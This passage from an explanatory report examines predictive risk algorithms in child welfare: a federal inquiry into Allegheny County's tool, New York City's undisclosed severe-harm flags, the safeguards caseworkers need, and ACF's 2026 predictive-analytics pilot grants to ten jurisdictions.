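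In 2023 the Justice Department was reportedly examining the tool, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The county replied that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions. Neither point answers a complaint about disability. The gap between Black and white families can shrink while parents with a mental illness still get higher scores than equally safe parents without one. Staff can correct for this only if they know that a treatment record raised the score.

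The inquiry does not appear to have produced a public result. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) described it in July 2026 as open since 2022, with no published findings. That newsletter is hostile to predictive tools and is not an official source, and the department could have closed the matter without announcing it. The inquiry is therefore not evidence of whether the tool is lawful.

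The question would be hard to settle even if the county cooperated fully. The county probably learns of many parents' disabilities only through the public services they use. Comparing parents with and without a recorded disability would therefore largely mean comparing users of public services with everyone else, and those groups also differ in income.

### New York City's undisclosed flags

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has disclosed that it uses predictive models, but it has not told the families it scores. According to the Social Science Research Council, the agency began using a model in 2017 to predict repeat maltreatment in families receiving preventive services, and added one for severe harm in 2018. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the second model, drawing partly on an internal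 audit that reporters obtained through a public records request.

The agency's own analysts built the model from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. It uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretakers' physical and mental health, and the length of calls about the child. Parents can do little about most of these, so publishing the list would give them few ways to lower their scores. It would still let parents, their lawyers and outside researchers ask whether the agency should use the variables.

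ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give only 200 or 300 cases a month an extra review, and it uses the model to help choose which ones. A senior specialist may then meet the investigators and tell them to interview relatives, consult clinical experts or speak to the agency's lawyers. The agency does not tell the family, the family's lawyer or the caseworker that the algorithm flagged the case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that the evidence her office receives contains no hint that the agency used such a tool.

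Hiding the flag from caseworkers may stop them from treating it as evidence against a parent, which is why Allegheny does not show scores to investigators. But a New York caseworker who suddenly has to discuss a family with a senior specialist can guess that something marked the family as dangerous. She cannot find out what it was, so she cannot tell the specialist when the flag is based on an outdated record.

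The public learned of the model through the annual reports in which city agencies must list their automated tools, where ACS mentioned it only briefly. According to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, the agency says its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. Agency spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that staff decide on any intervention and that only a small fraction of cases end in removal.

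This defence rules out the worst possibility, a computer that removes children, but it does not show that being flagged is harmless. Relatives and teachers may have to answer questions that investigators would not otherwise have asked, and their answers can end up before a judge. Choosing which families to scrutinise in this way is a decision about those families, even though another person decides what to do next.

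The agency's audit found reasons both to use the model and to oversee it. The model identified past cases of severe harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one. But severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The auditors also thought the training data was probably somewhat biased, because the agency investigates some groups disproportionately often. They thought geographic variables could partly stand in for race, too. Kaufman said the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group.

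Accurate records can cause problems too. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, was investigated in 2021 and 2022. She says the agency found no basis for either case, and she blames the calls on a former boyfriend and a business partner. A right to correct errors would not help her, because the model counts calls about a child and the calls did take place. She would need a chance to add her explanation to the file, or a rule that deletes unfounded reports after some time. But deleting those reports can also remove signs of real danger. In Los Angeles, many of the children who died had earlier allegations that investigators had not substantiated.

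New York could test how its extra review affects a case by choosing some cases by lottery, since it cannot review them all. Kaufman said that ACS has not studied this and that it would not be feasible to design such an experiment, but researchers in Northampton County randomised supervisors' access to scores. Each month New York could review the 150 highest-scoring cases, as it does now, and another 100 chosen by lottery from the next 200. After a year it could compare the 1,200 cases chosen by lottery with the 1,200 that were not. If the review cut the share of children with a new confirmed injury from 10% to 6.5%, the comparison would have almost a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Kaufman would be right about the rarest outcomes. If severe harm fell from 1% to 0.5%, the groups would have about 12 cases and 6, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

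Some New Yorkers want stronger rules. Jennifer Gutiérrez, a city council member, has proposed external teams to oversee the city's automated tools. A state bill called the Digital Fairness Act would require a civil rights audit before an agency uses such a tool, and would give people notice and a way to contest decisions. These were still proposals in 2025.

### What a worker needs from her agency

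A worker who relies on a score needs her agency to make several checks for her. First, people who did not build the model should test it on recent cases, and the agency should give her the results in a form she can use. Allegheny has hired outside evaluators and given the ACLU's auditors anonymised data, which is more than most agencies are known to have done.

However, Allegheny County's summaries need care. Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* estimates that the tool cut the gap between Black and white removal rates by 73% among referrals the county investigated. The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues estimates that the gap in removals within three months fell by 48%. The figures may measure different things, but a worker who saw only the larger one would expect too much of the tool.

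The agency also has to check the data that reach the model every day. Suppose 60% of referred families normally have an earlier referral, and the county handles 80 referrals a day. The software should find an earlier referral for about 48 families. If a faulty query returns zero for a quarter of them, the count drops to 36. That could be an unusual day, but over five days the count would be about 180 instead of 240, which would almost never happen by chance. An automatic comparison like this could have revealed Allegheny's false zeros within weeks if they were common enough. FREOPP (2026) points out that agencies can often add a model without replacing their computer systems, because it uses information they already hold. This makes a model cheaper to install, but agencies shouldn't spend less on these checks, because Allegheny's trouble arose in the connection to existing data.

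Workers need to know when not to use the score, for example when a family has just moved from another state. They also need somewhere to report a score that looks wrong, and a reply that does more than defend it. If workers learn that reporting errors is a waste of time, the people best placed to notice errors will stop reporting them.

Authority to override a score does little good if workers think using it will count against them, as some in Allegheny did. An agency could review random samples of both overrides and decisions that followed the score, asking the same questions about each, instead of counting overrides. Workers would then have no reason to agree with a score just to avoid attention.

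An agency should also decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off. It might stop showing scores if a fault affects more than 5% of them, or if courts remove children who score 20 no more often than children who score 15. Without such a rule, officials who have paid for a tool and defended it in public have an incentive to explain each problem away. Publishing the rule would show workers that the agency takes the possibility of failure seriously.

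Allegheny County says on its evaluation page that using algorithms in sensitive areas "mandates high transparency" and clear communication with everyone involved. The county meets that standard best with researchers, less well with its own screeners, and least well with parents.

### The federal programme

The federal government now encourages agencies to adopt these models. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, argued for them in an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). The brief says manual tools have "minimal predictive accuracy" and cites randomised trials as evidence that predictive models can improve safety and reduce disparities. It is right to say only that they "can", because the main trial of children's safety found a small effect close to the threshold of significance. An internal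 ACF report described by Route Fifty concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, but warns that the tools cannot replace a strong workforce and need feedback loops.

In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million to help state, territorial and tribal agencies pilot predictive analytics. ACF's notice to applicants, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), includes some of the safeguards workers need.

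| Safeguard | Project requirements and scoring criteria |
|---|---|
| Independent validation | Testing and evaluation, but no outside evaluator |
| Checks on live inputs | Continuous monitoring and processes to support data quality |
| Stated limits | Credit for experience with the limits of such tools |
| A route for reporting errors | None specified |
| Authority to override | "Clinical overrides" as part of setting risk thresholds |
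| A rule for withdrawal | Recalibration, but no point at which to stop |
| Notice to families | Community engagement, but no notice to individual families |

Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for an applicant's experience and expertise and 10 for its evaluation plan. Joining or promising to join A Home for Every Child, the administration's campaign for more foster homes, could earn an applicant another 10 points, as many as its evaluation plan could.

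ACF also sought applicants with experience in "bias mitigation", but barred them from spending the grant money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. An agency could reasonably wonder whether it could use the grant to audit racial gaps in its scores. ACF should say explicitly whether it can, because an agency that skips the audit for fear of breaking the rules cannot tell its workers whether the scores are equally accurate for Black and white children.

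ACF made the awards to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice dated August 13. Each was to receive about $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on September 30, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making".

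Not all child welfare algorithms score hotline reports. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) describes a system for matching children with foster families. A bad match can also hurt a child, but the people the system describes are in a different position from a parent who does not know that anyone has reported her.

Nebraska's plan is closer to the tools in this debate. In Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the state promises to build and maintain its models itself, without an outside vendor or proprietary system. That should make it easier for the state to disclose how the models work, since no vendor contract would restrict it. But Nebraska also wants to identify families at higher risk "before a crisis occurs". If that includes families nobody has reported, the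 state will need a new justification for searching their records, because the one Dare and Gambrill give depends on a call to the hotline.

Adams told StateScoop that any state can already claim federal money for part of the cost of predictive models, even without a grant, and ACF matches 50% of certain expenses. The grant notice's monitoring and override requirements apply only to the ten recipients, so other states that use the matching funds may have to write their own.
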